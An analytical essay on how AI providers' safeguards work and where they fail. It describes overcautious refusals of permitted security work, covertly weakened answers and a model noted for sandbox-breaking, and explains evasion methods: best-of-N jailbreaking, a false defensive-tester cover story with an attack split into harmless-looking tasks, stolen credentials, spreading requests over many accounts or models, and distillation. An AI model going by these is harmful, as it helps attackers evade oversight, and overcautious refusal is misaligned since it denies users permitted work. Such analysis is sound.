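Customers sometimes also pay directly for a filter's mistakes. If a classifier for biology, distillation or work on building advanced language models stops a request to Opus 5 or 5.5 before the model has written anything, Anthropic still charges for the request. It does this to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive, and limits the charges to subjects where it says its false-positive rates are lowest. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests stopped at that stage.

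But a low false-positive rate doesn't guarantee that most of the people charged are attackers. In the example with 100 million requests, a rate of 0.05% produced more than 50 mistaken blocks for every correct one. Biology may be similar if misuse is very rare. Distillation could be different, since someone copying a model may send a great many requests.

A provider can also limit a model's answers without telling the user. Anthropic at first did this for some requests about developing advanced language models. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company said that a visible filter takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. It then called hiding the limits "the wrong tradeoff" and made them visible. A customer who doesn't know that a filter has mistakenly limited an answer can't appeal or try another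 model, and may rely on the worse answer.

Flagging a conversation for later review disrupts the user less than blocking it, so providers can tolerate more mistakes when flagging. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation after answering. On Fable 5, the system found 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a reported false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, 100 million harmless conversations would produce a million false alarms. A provider could hardly block that many harmless conversations, but it can review the most serious flags first.

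### Filters that customers can adjust

Providers can leave some of these decisions to their customers. Since 2022, OpenAI has offered API customers a free moderation tool that scores text for categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. The customer decides what to do with the scores. A tutoring company might set a lower threshold for violence than a company that helps people write crime novels. Each company then loses sales through its own mistakes, unlike Latitude, which lost players over a filter it rushed to build to satisfy OpenAI.

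Microsoft has let Azure customers adjust how severe content must be before its filters block it, but has let only customers it approves turn the filters off. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a similar approval process for security work. Customers can apply directly or link their account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, although access through Amazon's Bedrock must wait for the new system that lets customers store their own records.

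| Access level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, checking and confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None; Anthropic reviews these with the US government |

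Verification gives the provider information that the request doesn't contain. A request for help breaking into a server is much less likely to be harmful if it comes from a registered testing firm, so p falls and the provider can safely answer. Most of the burden falls on the applicant. Individuals have to show government identification and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations needs at least two certified testers and evidence of recent work for a client. Anthropic also keeps data from everyone in the programme except organisations that already have an exemption.

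Approval covers the customer's own security work. A firm that wants to use Claude on behalf of its clients must apply again, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let clients prompt the less restricted model themselves. Anthropic would otherwise have to trust the firm to vet people Anthropic hasn't checked.

### The complaints of autumn 2026

In late October 2026, a security researcher known online as log4j reported that OpenAI had disabled their ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse". The researcher had been posting about taking control of a Samsung television to find out what data it collected. According to the Vietnamese article *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, the researcher denied using OpenAI's service to find or exploit security flaws, and by 28 October OpenAI had not confirmed what triggered the ban.

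OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni responded to the wider complaints on X. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*, he said the blocks were largely accidental and OpenAI was fixing them. He also said users should not lose their accounts just for reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished product works without its original code or plans.

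Around the same time, users complained that Claude refused similar work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* collected reports that it had refused to analyse a Windows crash, remove unwanted software from a television, or check the security of users' own games. Some of the refusals may have been unrelated to cybersecurity. One user posted what they claimed was a new instruction telling Claude not to recreate existing games, but nobody had confirmed that it was real. Tom's Hardware found no official statement from Anthropic about the complaints.

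On 6 October, Anthropic expanded its verification programme from one level of access to three. The site thought the programme had started that day and suspected a link with the complaints. The link is weak, because the programme already existed and the complaints began more than two weeks after the expansion.

*Fuck your AI safeguards* (./techtipsy, 19 November 2026) describes a software engineer's similar experience. He had asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product he was developing. It found a flaw that took one line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He objected that, to protect his own service, he would have to wait days for an exemption, give up any data-retention exemption and send in his passport or identity card. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model hosted in the EU.

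*Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that Anthropic's usage policy explicitly permits security research on systems the user owns, and that a block doesn't necessarily mean the user broke the rules. The engineer's request seems to have been within the policy but caught by the filter. His post received more than 500 points on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, so the subject interested many people, but the score doesn't measure how many of them Claude had blocked.

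Similarly, Matt Brown, a security consultant, said that overcautious safeguards were encouraging him to invest in his own hardware and other models. He used GLM 5.3 to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor attached to his propane tank.

These are individual accounts, mostly from the people affected, and some may leave out details that would make a block look more reasonable. We can't tell from them how often the filters are wrong, because nobody knows how many similar requests succeeded. But Anthropic charges for early blocks only in the subjects with the lowest false-positive rates, and cybersecurity is not among them, so its cybersecurity filter probably makes mistakes more often than the filters for those subjects.

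Reverse engineering is also hard to classify. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 count reverse engineering malware as benign, and Opus 5 and 5.5 should let users scan source code for flaws. But searching for flaws in a finished program without its source code may trigger the filter on those two models, and people studying their own televisions usually don't have the source code.

./techtipsy argues that criminals use models without safeguards. That is a good argument about ordinary security work, which GLM 5.3 could do well enough for ./techtipsy and Brown. Blocking such work drives customers away and does little to stop attackers, who can use the same open-weight model. The argument is much weaker for flaws that only the strongest models can find. Anthropic says it doesn't aim to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can find, but its safety margin blocks many of those searches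 anyway.

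## How does monitoring for misuse conflict with customers' privacy?

A safety classifier that reads one request can't tell a security engineer from a thief if both ask the same question. The provider can learn more by watching what a customer does over days or weeks, but to do that it usually has to store what the customer typed. Many businesses have promised their own clients that no outsider will hold such records.

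### What a longer record adds

In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software. In a later conversation, the same person asks about remote access or about what security tools can detect. Each question is ordinary, but the questions together may be preparation for an attack.

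An invented example shows how much an account's history can add. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to somebody planning an attack, and attackers are ten times as likely as other customers to ask each of three such questions. A provider that judges every request separately would put the chance that the account belongs to an attacker at about 0.1% each time. A provider that considers the questions together would raise its estimate to about 1% after the second and 9% after the third.

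The 9% figure assumes that honest customers who ask one of the questions are no more likely to ask the others. But a company's security team might ask all three, so the true figure would be lower. Keeping a longer record helps a developer identify attackers, but it also flags people who defend against them.

Providers can detect some patterns of misuse without storing text. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies storage partly by "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, at least one of 300 will work about 95% of the time. But if the classifier flags the failed attempts, the provider can notice the attack by counting flags. Anthropic keeps classifier results even for customers with zero data retention, so it could presumably do this already.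 Houze's example is a better argument for storing text, because the classifier may never flag those requests.

| What the provider examines | What it can notice | What it has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| One request | A plainly harmful question | Nothing after the answer |
| An account's classifier results | Repeated attempts to get past a filter | Scores and times, but no text |
| An account's past requests | Harmless-looking steps towards an attack, or a sudden change in behaviour | The text, or a detailed summary |
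| Many accounts together | One group working through several accounts | Text or summaries from many customers, and account details that might link them |

### What each provider keeps

OpenAI normally keeps API prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and does not train on them unless the customer agrees. Customers can apply for "modified abuse monitoring", which keeps their text out of these logs, or for zero data retention, which also stops some features from saving conversations. The exemption does not cover features that depend on storage, such as uploaded files and fine-tuning. OpenAI must approve either arrangement, and the customer then becomes responsible for making sure its users follow the rules.

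Anthropic approves zero data retention one organisation at a time. Its Fable and Mythos models remain under the 30-day rule, which has applied to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 since 9 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Eligible customers can temporarily use Fable without storage, but only for internal business applications.

For customers who buy through a cloud company, the terms again depend on who runs the service. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic processes the data on Microsoft Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS, while Amazon processes it on Bedrock and Google on Google Cloud's Agent Platform. If a company buys Claude from Amazon, either Amazon or Anthropic could therefore handle its data. For OpenAI's models on Azure, Singh (2025), writing for Microsoft in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, said that Microsoft kept prompts for up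 to 30 days. Google's 2025 policy for its Gemini API set a longer period of 55 days.

| Service | Normal storage | Who can avoid it | Monitoring that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days | Customers OpenAI approves | Classifiers check each request |
| Claude API, most models | Anthropic's standard period | Organisations Anthropic approves | Classifiers check requests, and Anthropic keeps the results |
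| Claude API, Fable models | At least 30 days | Eligible customers, for a limited time | Classifiers and account enforcement |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Up to 30 days (2025) | Customers Microsoft approves | Automated checks without human review |
| Fable on Bedrock or Google Cloud | At least 30 days, in the cloud company's systems | Eligible customers, for a limited time | Classifiers and account enforcement |

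Providers may still store some data from customers who have zero data retention. OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse and keeps suspected examples for its staff to review, because US law requires it to report such material. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention for a particular customer and model after written notice. It may then keep encrypted records that its staff can't review unless the law requires it. If OpenAI considers this necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may instead keep the conversations its classifiers flag and let staff read them. Anthropic's zero-retention agreements also allow storage to combat misuse or harm. Customers with zero retention therefore still have to trust the provider's judgement about when to store their data.

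### Why customers want nothing stored

Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including large banks, when it looked for an alternative to its 30-day rule. Their objections were mostly practical, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. When a business lets another company store sensitive data, it may have to notify all its clients and change its contracts. Some businesses must also follow rules on who may see privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information or reports on drug safety, and even a careful, well-trained reviewer at the provider is an outsider.

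Law firms need to keep their clients' information confidential. Harvey sells AI software to lawyers, and its *Extended AI Features* lists Fable 5 as an optional extra without zero data retention and with possible human review. A firm can leave the model off and use the rest of the product.

A party to a lawsuit may also demand stored records. When The New York Times demanded user data, OpenAI explained that it deletes API logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them longer. If a provider never stores a customer's text, it cannot hand that text over to a court or have it stolen.

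Banks and law firms are unlikely to be planning cyberattacks themselves, but a criminal who steals an exempt bank's access key also gets the bank's exemption. The provider then can't compare the thief's requests with what the bank normally asks. Anthropic says it has seen criminals steal or misuse business customers' credentials. An exempt customer may also run a product with thousands of end users, about whom the provider knows almost nothing.

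Abuse detection can also be less accurate when no person reads the flagged text, as Microsoft warns about its own system on Azure. Reviewers can confirm real misuse and dismiss false alarms. They may also notice misuse nobody had thought to look for, such as the spam for dubious medical products that OpenAI found among GPT-3's users.

### Software that reads what staff can't

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) proposes Private Safety Processing, a way to detect patterns of misuse without OpenAI's staff seeing any text. The customer would store its prompts and the model's answers on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's software would look for signs of misuse across related conversations. The customer would receive the full alert, while OpenAI would learn only the type of activity and its severity. OpenAI also planned a version in which OpenAI would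 store the text, encrypted with a key that only the customer holds.

Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September. It lets customers hold the 30 days of records themselves, and The Stack presented it as a way to win back those put off by the original rule. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but the cloud company charges for storing and moving the data.

The two systems handle misuse by the customer differently. OpenAI can cut off an account based on the type and severity of the activity. Anthropic says its flags go "directly to the customer and their people take it from there". This helps a bank whose key was stolen, but not if the person reading the alert is the attacker. Anthropic reduces that risk by limiting who can use the system.

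OpenAI's approach may cut off an innocent customer without anyone reading what they wrote, and the customer may then have to reveal private text to win an appeal. Neither announcement gives detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how much worse automated review is at finding misuse than staff with access to the logs.

### What monitoring has caught

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had acted against five state-linked hacking groups, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. OpenAI closed their accounts. The groups had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as researching targets, translating documents, fixing code and drafting text for phishing emails. Microsoft already tracked these groups through their attacks elsewhere, but OpenAI held the record of what they had asked its models. In a later submission to the US government, OpenAI didn't say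 how long the groups had used its models before anyone noticed.

Anthropic reported a more serious case in November 2025. In mid-September it had noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and traced the activity to a group it believed was working for the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

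The hackers had told Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive tests, and had divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them and warned the organisations affected. It detected the attack too late to protect the first victims, but may have protected others. A victim could at best see the intrusion into its own network, whereas Anthropic could see the cover story and how the tasks fitted together. A filter that examined each task separately would have missed much of this.

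Anthropic's more recent description, from September 2026, is vaguer. Anthropic wrote that it had seen attempted misuse over the preceding few months, ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of it through stolen business accounts, but it gave no number of cases or detection times. It was also defending an unpopular retention rule, so it had a reason to stress the danger.

In the same submission, OpenAI argued that it could not have disrupted the hackers of 2024 if it had published the models' weights, because they could have run the models on their own hardware. A state could easily afford the chips to do this. The argument holds for the methods OpenAI used, since it can't read prompts or close accounts when a model runs on someone else's computer.

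But closing an account is only one way to disrupt a hacking group. However the hackers run their model, they still have to reach a victim's network, where the victim or a security company may stop them. If they rented an open-weight model from a hosting company, that company could monitor them and cut them off, although a careful group would avoid renting. The hackers may also have simply moved to another model after OpenAI closed their accounts. So "impossible" is fair for closing accounts, which is OpenAI's own method, but too strong for disruption in general.

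To catch the hackers, OpenAI needed to see their prompts as well as control the weights. If the hackers had bought access to a model through a cloud company that hides prompts from the developer, the cloud company would have had to catch them. With zero data retention, whoever was monitoring would have had much less evidence.

These groups used American companies' hosted models even though open-weight models were available. They may have been careless, or found the hosted models good enough to justify the risk of getting caught. As open models improve, cautious hackers have less reason to use hosted ones, so a growing share of the hackers that monitoring catches will probably be careless.

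### Proving who you are

A provider can also learn about customers by asking for proof of identity. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced verification for organisations that wanted to use certain models. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* reported that verification required a government ID and one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI may now also ask for business records, such as the organisation's registered name and address, according to its *API Organization Verification*.

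Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called the verification check a "baby step". She pointed out that criminals can take over an account that has already passed, so a provider also has to look for abnormal behaviour. Verification therefore works best alongside the monitoring that many customers dislike.

OpenAI began a stricter scheme for cybersecurity work, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It started with automated identity checks, and OpenAI later added levels for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The scheme now has two levels, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program similarly gives users access in exchange for information about themselves.

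| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Identity check for individuals; organisations describe themselves and their security work | Government ID and possibly a selfie; organisations add registration details |
| Extra proof for attack testing | Separate approval and stronger verification | Evidence of experience, background checks and tighter network controls |
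| What defenders gain | Fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on Astra | Fewer blocks on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos |
| What approved attack testers gain | Fewer refusals on Astra, and specialised cyber models | Break-in tests and writing attack tools |
| Waiting time | No published target | Two days for defenders; two weeks or more for attack testers |
| Data retention | Zero data retention needs separate approval | Required, unless the organisation has an exemption |

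Both companies limit individuals to the defensive level, but Anthropic's is more useful because it includes Mythos. An individual with Daybreak Blue gets fewer refusals only on weaker models. OpenAI also says that a purchase or contract can't guarantee access, so it is prepared to turn down some paying customers.

Customers who want these abilities generally have to let the provider see more. Anthropic's undated *Cyber Use Case* form barred organisations with zero data retention from the programme, but Anthropic now admits those that have an exemption for its strongest models. OpenAI lets approved organisations use GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable cyber model, with zero data retention only if they set up Private Safety Processing.

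There is a good reason for this, since a model that refuses less can do more damage if misused. But it is awkward for customers who want security help to protect something confidential, as ./techtipsy complained.

Both providers have tried to deal with stolen accounts. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to sign in with a physical security key. Anyone who loses all their keys and recovery codes may never get the account back. Anthropic requires customers at the defensive level to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys at that level. A stolen key will then work for less time, though a thief who gets into an employee's computer may still be able to use the account.

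Identity checks also create new private records. Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to collect and hold applicants' IDs and selfies. Honest researchers therefore have to trust another company with their data, and determined criminals may still use somebody else's documents. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that its checks won't prevent all misuse, but argues that they reduce it enough to offer riskier capabilities to more defenders.

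### Users the provider can't see

A verified company might pass its access on to people the provider has never checked. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell access or build it into products for others, and directs companies that want to do this to a separate partner programme. Anthropic has a separate approval for client work, which lets a security firm's staff use Claude for a client if they review the finished work and the client never sees the model's raw output. Only the firm's own staff then use the less restricted model.

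Access through another company's product also splits responsibility. Cursor sells a programming tool that runs on models from several developers. Its *Cyber Safeguards* explains that customers can apply for Anthropic's programme through Cursor's settings, but Anthropic sets the terms and Cursor takes on none of its obligations. Zero data retention is off for the less restricted models, so Anthropic can monitor requests even though the customer deals mainly with Cursor.

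Cloud platforms differ in how much customer activity they let Anthropic see. On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, customers doing work under the Cyber Verification Program have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use. Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of flagged requests that the programme normally requires. On Bedrock, Anthropic therefore admits only customers with a retention exemption, who are the ones it can monitor least. This makes sense if Anthropic has already checked them thoroughly, but it offers little protection if somebody steals their credentials.

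Attackers can also stay below a provider's limits by using several accounts. Suppose a provider investigates any account that makes 20 suspicious requests in a month. An attacker who needs 100 can make 10 from each of 10 accounts without triggering an investigation. People collecting answers for distillation can do the same.

Under OpenAI's 90-day rule, an attacker with only one ID would need more than two years to verify ten organisations. Ten borrowed or stolen IDs would remove the delay, and the provider would then have to link the accounts through similar requests, payment details or internet addresses. If those accounts had zero data retention, the provider couldn't compare their past requests without a system like Private Safety Processing.

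An attacker can also split a plan across several models, asking OpenAI's for one step, Anthropic's for the next, and an open-weight model run at home for the rest. Neither company's logs would then contain the whole plan. The companies could compare their records, but this might send customers' text to a provider those customers never agreed to deal with.

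## Which restrictions protect the public, and which protect the business?

A company that collects a model's answers to train another model, a practice called distillation, may spread its requests over many accounts, as a hacking group might. Hackers mostly harm other people, but a company that trains a competing model on Claude's answers may take Anthropic's customers, so Anthropic would want to stop it even if no one else were at risk. Providers defend restrictions on distillation, and several other restrictions, as safety measures, though each also protects their sales.

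### What distillation takes

To distil a model, a developer sends it a large set of prompts, saves the answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's attempts, and the developer then trains the weaker one to score higher. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. They allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, averaging roughly 700 exchanges each.

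| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, and replies on political subjects that would satisfy censors |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, vision, and the ability to use tools and operate a computer |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and the use of tools |

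Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. In Moonshot's case, the request details matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic caught it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

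These details make the accusation credible, but Anthropic published its conclusions and not the records behind them. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story.

There was also a dispute over where illicit distillation ends and standard practice begins (Fortune, 2026). Using fake accounts breaks Anthropic's terms regardless of how the answers are used, but training one model on another's output is common. Many of Anthropic's competitors defended such training that July in an open letter about open-weight models. Willison was surprised that the letter included this defence.

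Blocking distillers costs a provider very little revenue. If the answers in the 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price of $15 per million, Anthropic would have earned about $480,000 from them. Long programming tasks could multiply that several times, but the total would still be a tiny share of Anthropic's revenue. A cheaper competitor could do Anthropic far more harm.

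Anthropic argues on safety grounds that a distilled copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is true of safety classifiers and account checks, which stay on the provider's side. A copy might learn some refusals, but a developer who wants useful training data will probably throw them away.

But the copy's developer can also train it to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around it, and a model trained from scratch can lack both safeguards. Anthropic gave no test results on how the three companies' models handled such requests. The safety argument also depends on which skills the copy acquires. Programming skill can help a hacker, so Anthropic had some reason to worry about what MiniMax was collecting. Blocking the collection of answers about data analysis would be much harder to justify on safety grounds.

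### Hidden reasoning and missing probabilities

Providers also make distillation harder by returning less information with each answer. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and a student model learns more from the full reasoning than from the answer alone. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the reasoning and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

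Competitors seem to find a model's reasoning valuable. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

OpenAI also had a safety reason for hiding o1's reasoning. It wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning for signs of bad intentions, so it did not want to train the model to make that reasoning presentable to customers. Untrained reasoning may contain things a company would rather not publish. That is a decent argument for hiding it from the general public, but not from vetted safety researchers. Hiding it also means that customers pay for reasoning they can't check.

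Token probabilities are another example. Before a model writes each token, it calculates how likely every possible token is to come next. An API can return some of these figures along with the text, so a developer might see 92% for "Paris" and 3% for "Lyon". Honest customers can use them to judge the model's confidence, but a distiller can also learn more from them than from the answer alone.

In 2024, a team led by Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind used the token probabilities returned by OpenAI's API to recover the final layer of two small, older models for less than $20 each. One layer is a small part of a model, so the team had not copied either model in full. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. Withholding probabilities also has a safety benefit, because an attacker can use them to tell whether rewording a prompt makes the model less likely to refuse.

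### Who may buy, and what they may build

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing national security. Anthropic gives up a large market by doing this, and the restriction would make sense even if China had no AI companies, because an army or a surveillance agency could still misuse Claude. But it also makes it harder for Chinese developers to study and copy the model.

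The ban was not very effective against the developers one might have expected it to stop. According to Anthropic, they bought access from proxy services, which resell Claude through networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from ordinary customers. The ban is probably better at keeping out a law-abiding Chinese tutoring company than a laboratory that can pay to get around it.

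Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers anywhere to use Claude to develop competing models, and OpenAI has a similar rule. Such a rule applies to careful competitors as well as reckless ones, and it would have no purpose if there were no competitors. I read this as a commercial term, although a provider can also use it to stop a dangerous project.

### Fable 5 and AI research

In June 2026, Anthropic went further and tried to enforce that rule inside the model. It disclosed this in the system card, or safety document, for Fable 5, released on 9 June; Willison (2026) preserved the original wording. When Anthropic's software detected requests aimed at developing the most advanced language models, it would make Claude less effective without telling the user. Examples of such work were building systems to train a model on huge amounts of text, building systems to spread that training over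 many computers, and designing AI chips.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's list of methods, which said it could change the prompt before the model read it, adjust the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction (a "steering vector"), or add a small set of retrained weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

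Researchers and developers objected within hours. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic conceded late on 10 June. On 11 June it replaced the passage in the system card. Flagged requests would now get the same visible fallback or refusal as those caught by Fable 5's other filters.

Anthropic wrote that it had "implemented" the hidden limits, so they were presumably active from launch. It said only that the visible version would arrive "this week". Nobody outside the company knows how many answers it weakened in the meantime.

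Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains the restriction in both versions. The company feared speeding up AI development, and in particular helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. It said it was unsure how severe these risks were. It also argued that a filter would mainly affect the developers most willing to break its terms, since others would already obey them.

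Anthropic later described the purpose more narrowly. According to Silicon Canals, a spokesperson said the restriction was meant to stop foreign adversaries from using Fable 5 to train competing models. Such developers use fake accounts, so it makes sense to filter their requests instead of relying on their stated locations. But the terms Anthropic was enforcing also apply to American competitors. A heading elsewhere in the system card still refers to the original limits as "our competitive use safeguards", which suggests they were not aimed only at preventing danger.

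### The case against Anthropic's exemption

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported criticism of the limits. Jeremy Howard, who had been undecided when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He argued that AI would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the affair greatly strengthened the view that AI safety had been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.

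Some critics had commercial or professional reasons of their own to object. Nathan Lambert works on open models, and Will Brown works for a start-up that develops them. The Decoder quotes Brown as saying that Anthropic seemed to trust nobody else to do AI research. But the strength of Howard's objection doesn't depend on who makes it.

Anthropic could reply that it exempts itself because its safeguards are better. That reply fits a worry about careless developers much better than a worry about the overall pace of AI development, which Anthropic's own research increases. Faster progress at Anthropic may also push its competitors to hurry. And Anthropic was judging its own safeguards against those of its competitors.

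The restriction may not have done much for safety either. In the same system card, Anthropic concluded that the underlying model was not close to replacing its researchers and had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace. Competitors could also use Opus 4.8 or another company's model instead, so if Fable 5 gave only a modest advantage, denying it to them would slow them only slightly. Introducing a filter before models become much better at AI research could still be useful practice, but that is a reason to test it openly.

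### What nobody has shown

Anthropic disclosed the June limits itself, but claims that it secretly weakens answers today need separate evidence. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks*, published on 27 November 2026, cites the card of 9 June and describes the hidden limits in the present tense, although Anthropic had withdrawn that version more than five months earlier.

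Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, has visible restrictions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that it blocks high-risk cybersecurity work, which goes to Opus 4.8 instead, and most biology research, which goes to Opus 5. In early testing, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic has also kept a filter on Opus 5 and 5.5 for work on building advanced language models.

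*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the version that METR, an independent evaluator, tested before release was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. This could also easily raise suspicion, since a deliberate limit could explain the difference, but so could ordinary changes late in training. Anthropic disclosed the difference, which counts slightly against a cover-up.

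Outsiders would struggle to settle such a question because a deliberately weakened answer can look like an ordinary mistake. If a hidden limit reduced a model's success on some kind of programming task from 80% to 75%, a researcher would need to run about 1,100 tasks on the limited version and another 1,100 on an unlimited version to have a good chance of detecting it. Only the provider has the unlimited version. The lasting damage from the June policy is that Anthropic showed it was able and willing to weaken answers secretly, and now it can't easily prove that it has stopped.

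### Researchers who need permission

A safety researcher who wants to know whether a model will help with a cyberattack has to ask it for that help. The request resembles the misuse that the provider's filters are meant to catch, and it usually breaks the usage policy, so the researcher may lose an account that a whole project depends on. Providers have a good reason not to exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher, since the hackers who used Claude Code in 2025 had claimed to be defensive testers. But a provider can also use the same rules to ban a researcher who keeps finding embarrassing flaws.

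In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour" for researchers who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Providers would promise not to sue these researchers or suspend their accounts for this work. Providers could let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies, to keep impostors out. Researchers could appeal against a suspension. Providers would lose almost nothing by promising not to sue. Protecting accounts is harder, because a criminal using one may do some damage before being identified.

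Providers have since opened more routes for approved testers. OpenAI and Anthropic give verified security workers wider access, and Anthropic has a similar programme for the life sciences. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around some of its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and the company Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 before its release. These arrangements produce useful evidence, but the provider still decides who takes part. A safe harbour would also protect researchers the provider had not chosen.

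Measures against distillation can make access harder for students, researchers and start-ups. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because people had most often used these routes to create fake accounts. The new checks may be harder for a student with a small budget to pass than for the operators of a proxy network.

Restrictions can also make it hard to measure how good a model is. Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a demanding academic test, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. It ranked at or near the top of several rankings when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but fell significantly when testers counted refusals as failures. Neither method is wrong, because the higher score is more relevant to customers in unrestricted fields and the lower one to customers whose questions often trigger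 the filters.

### The argument over open weights

In July 2026, critics accused Anthropic of wanting to restrict its competitors' products as well as its own. Moonshot, one of the companies Anthropic had accused of distillation, had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering measures including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation.

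*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 22 July 2026) pointed out that companies with closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, warned of regulatory capture, meaning that safety rules could end up protecting the largest companies from competition.

Within days, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and dozens of other companies had signed the letter that defended distillation and urged Washington not to restrict open weights. OpenAI signed too. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout. Anthropic lost some goodwill by refusing to sign, but some signers stood to benefit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that these models run on, and Microsoft and Google rent computers to people who use the models.

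Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He said he worried most about authoritarian governments building more powerful AI than America's, and next about others misusing AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. A ban on American businesses using Chinese open models would help with neither, because an army could use a model that was never published, and the businesses obeying the ban would not be the ones planning attacks. He acknowledged that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

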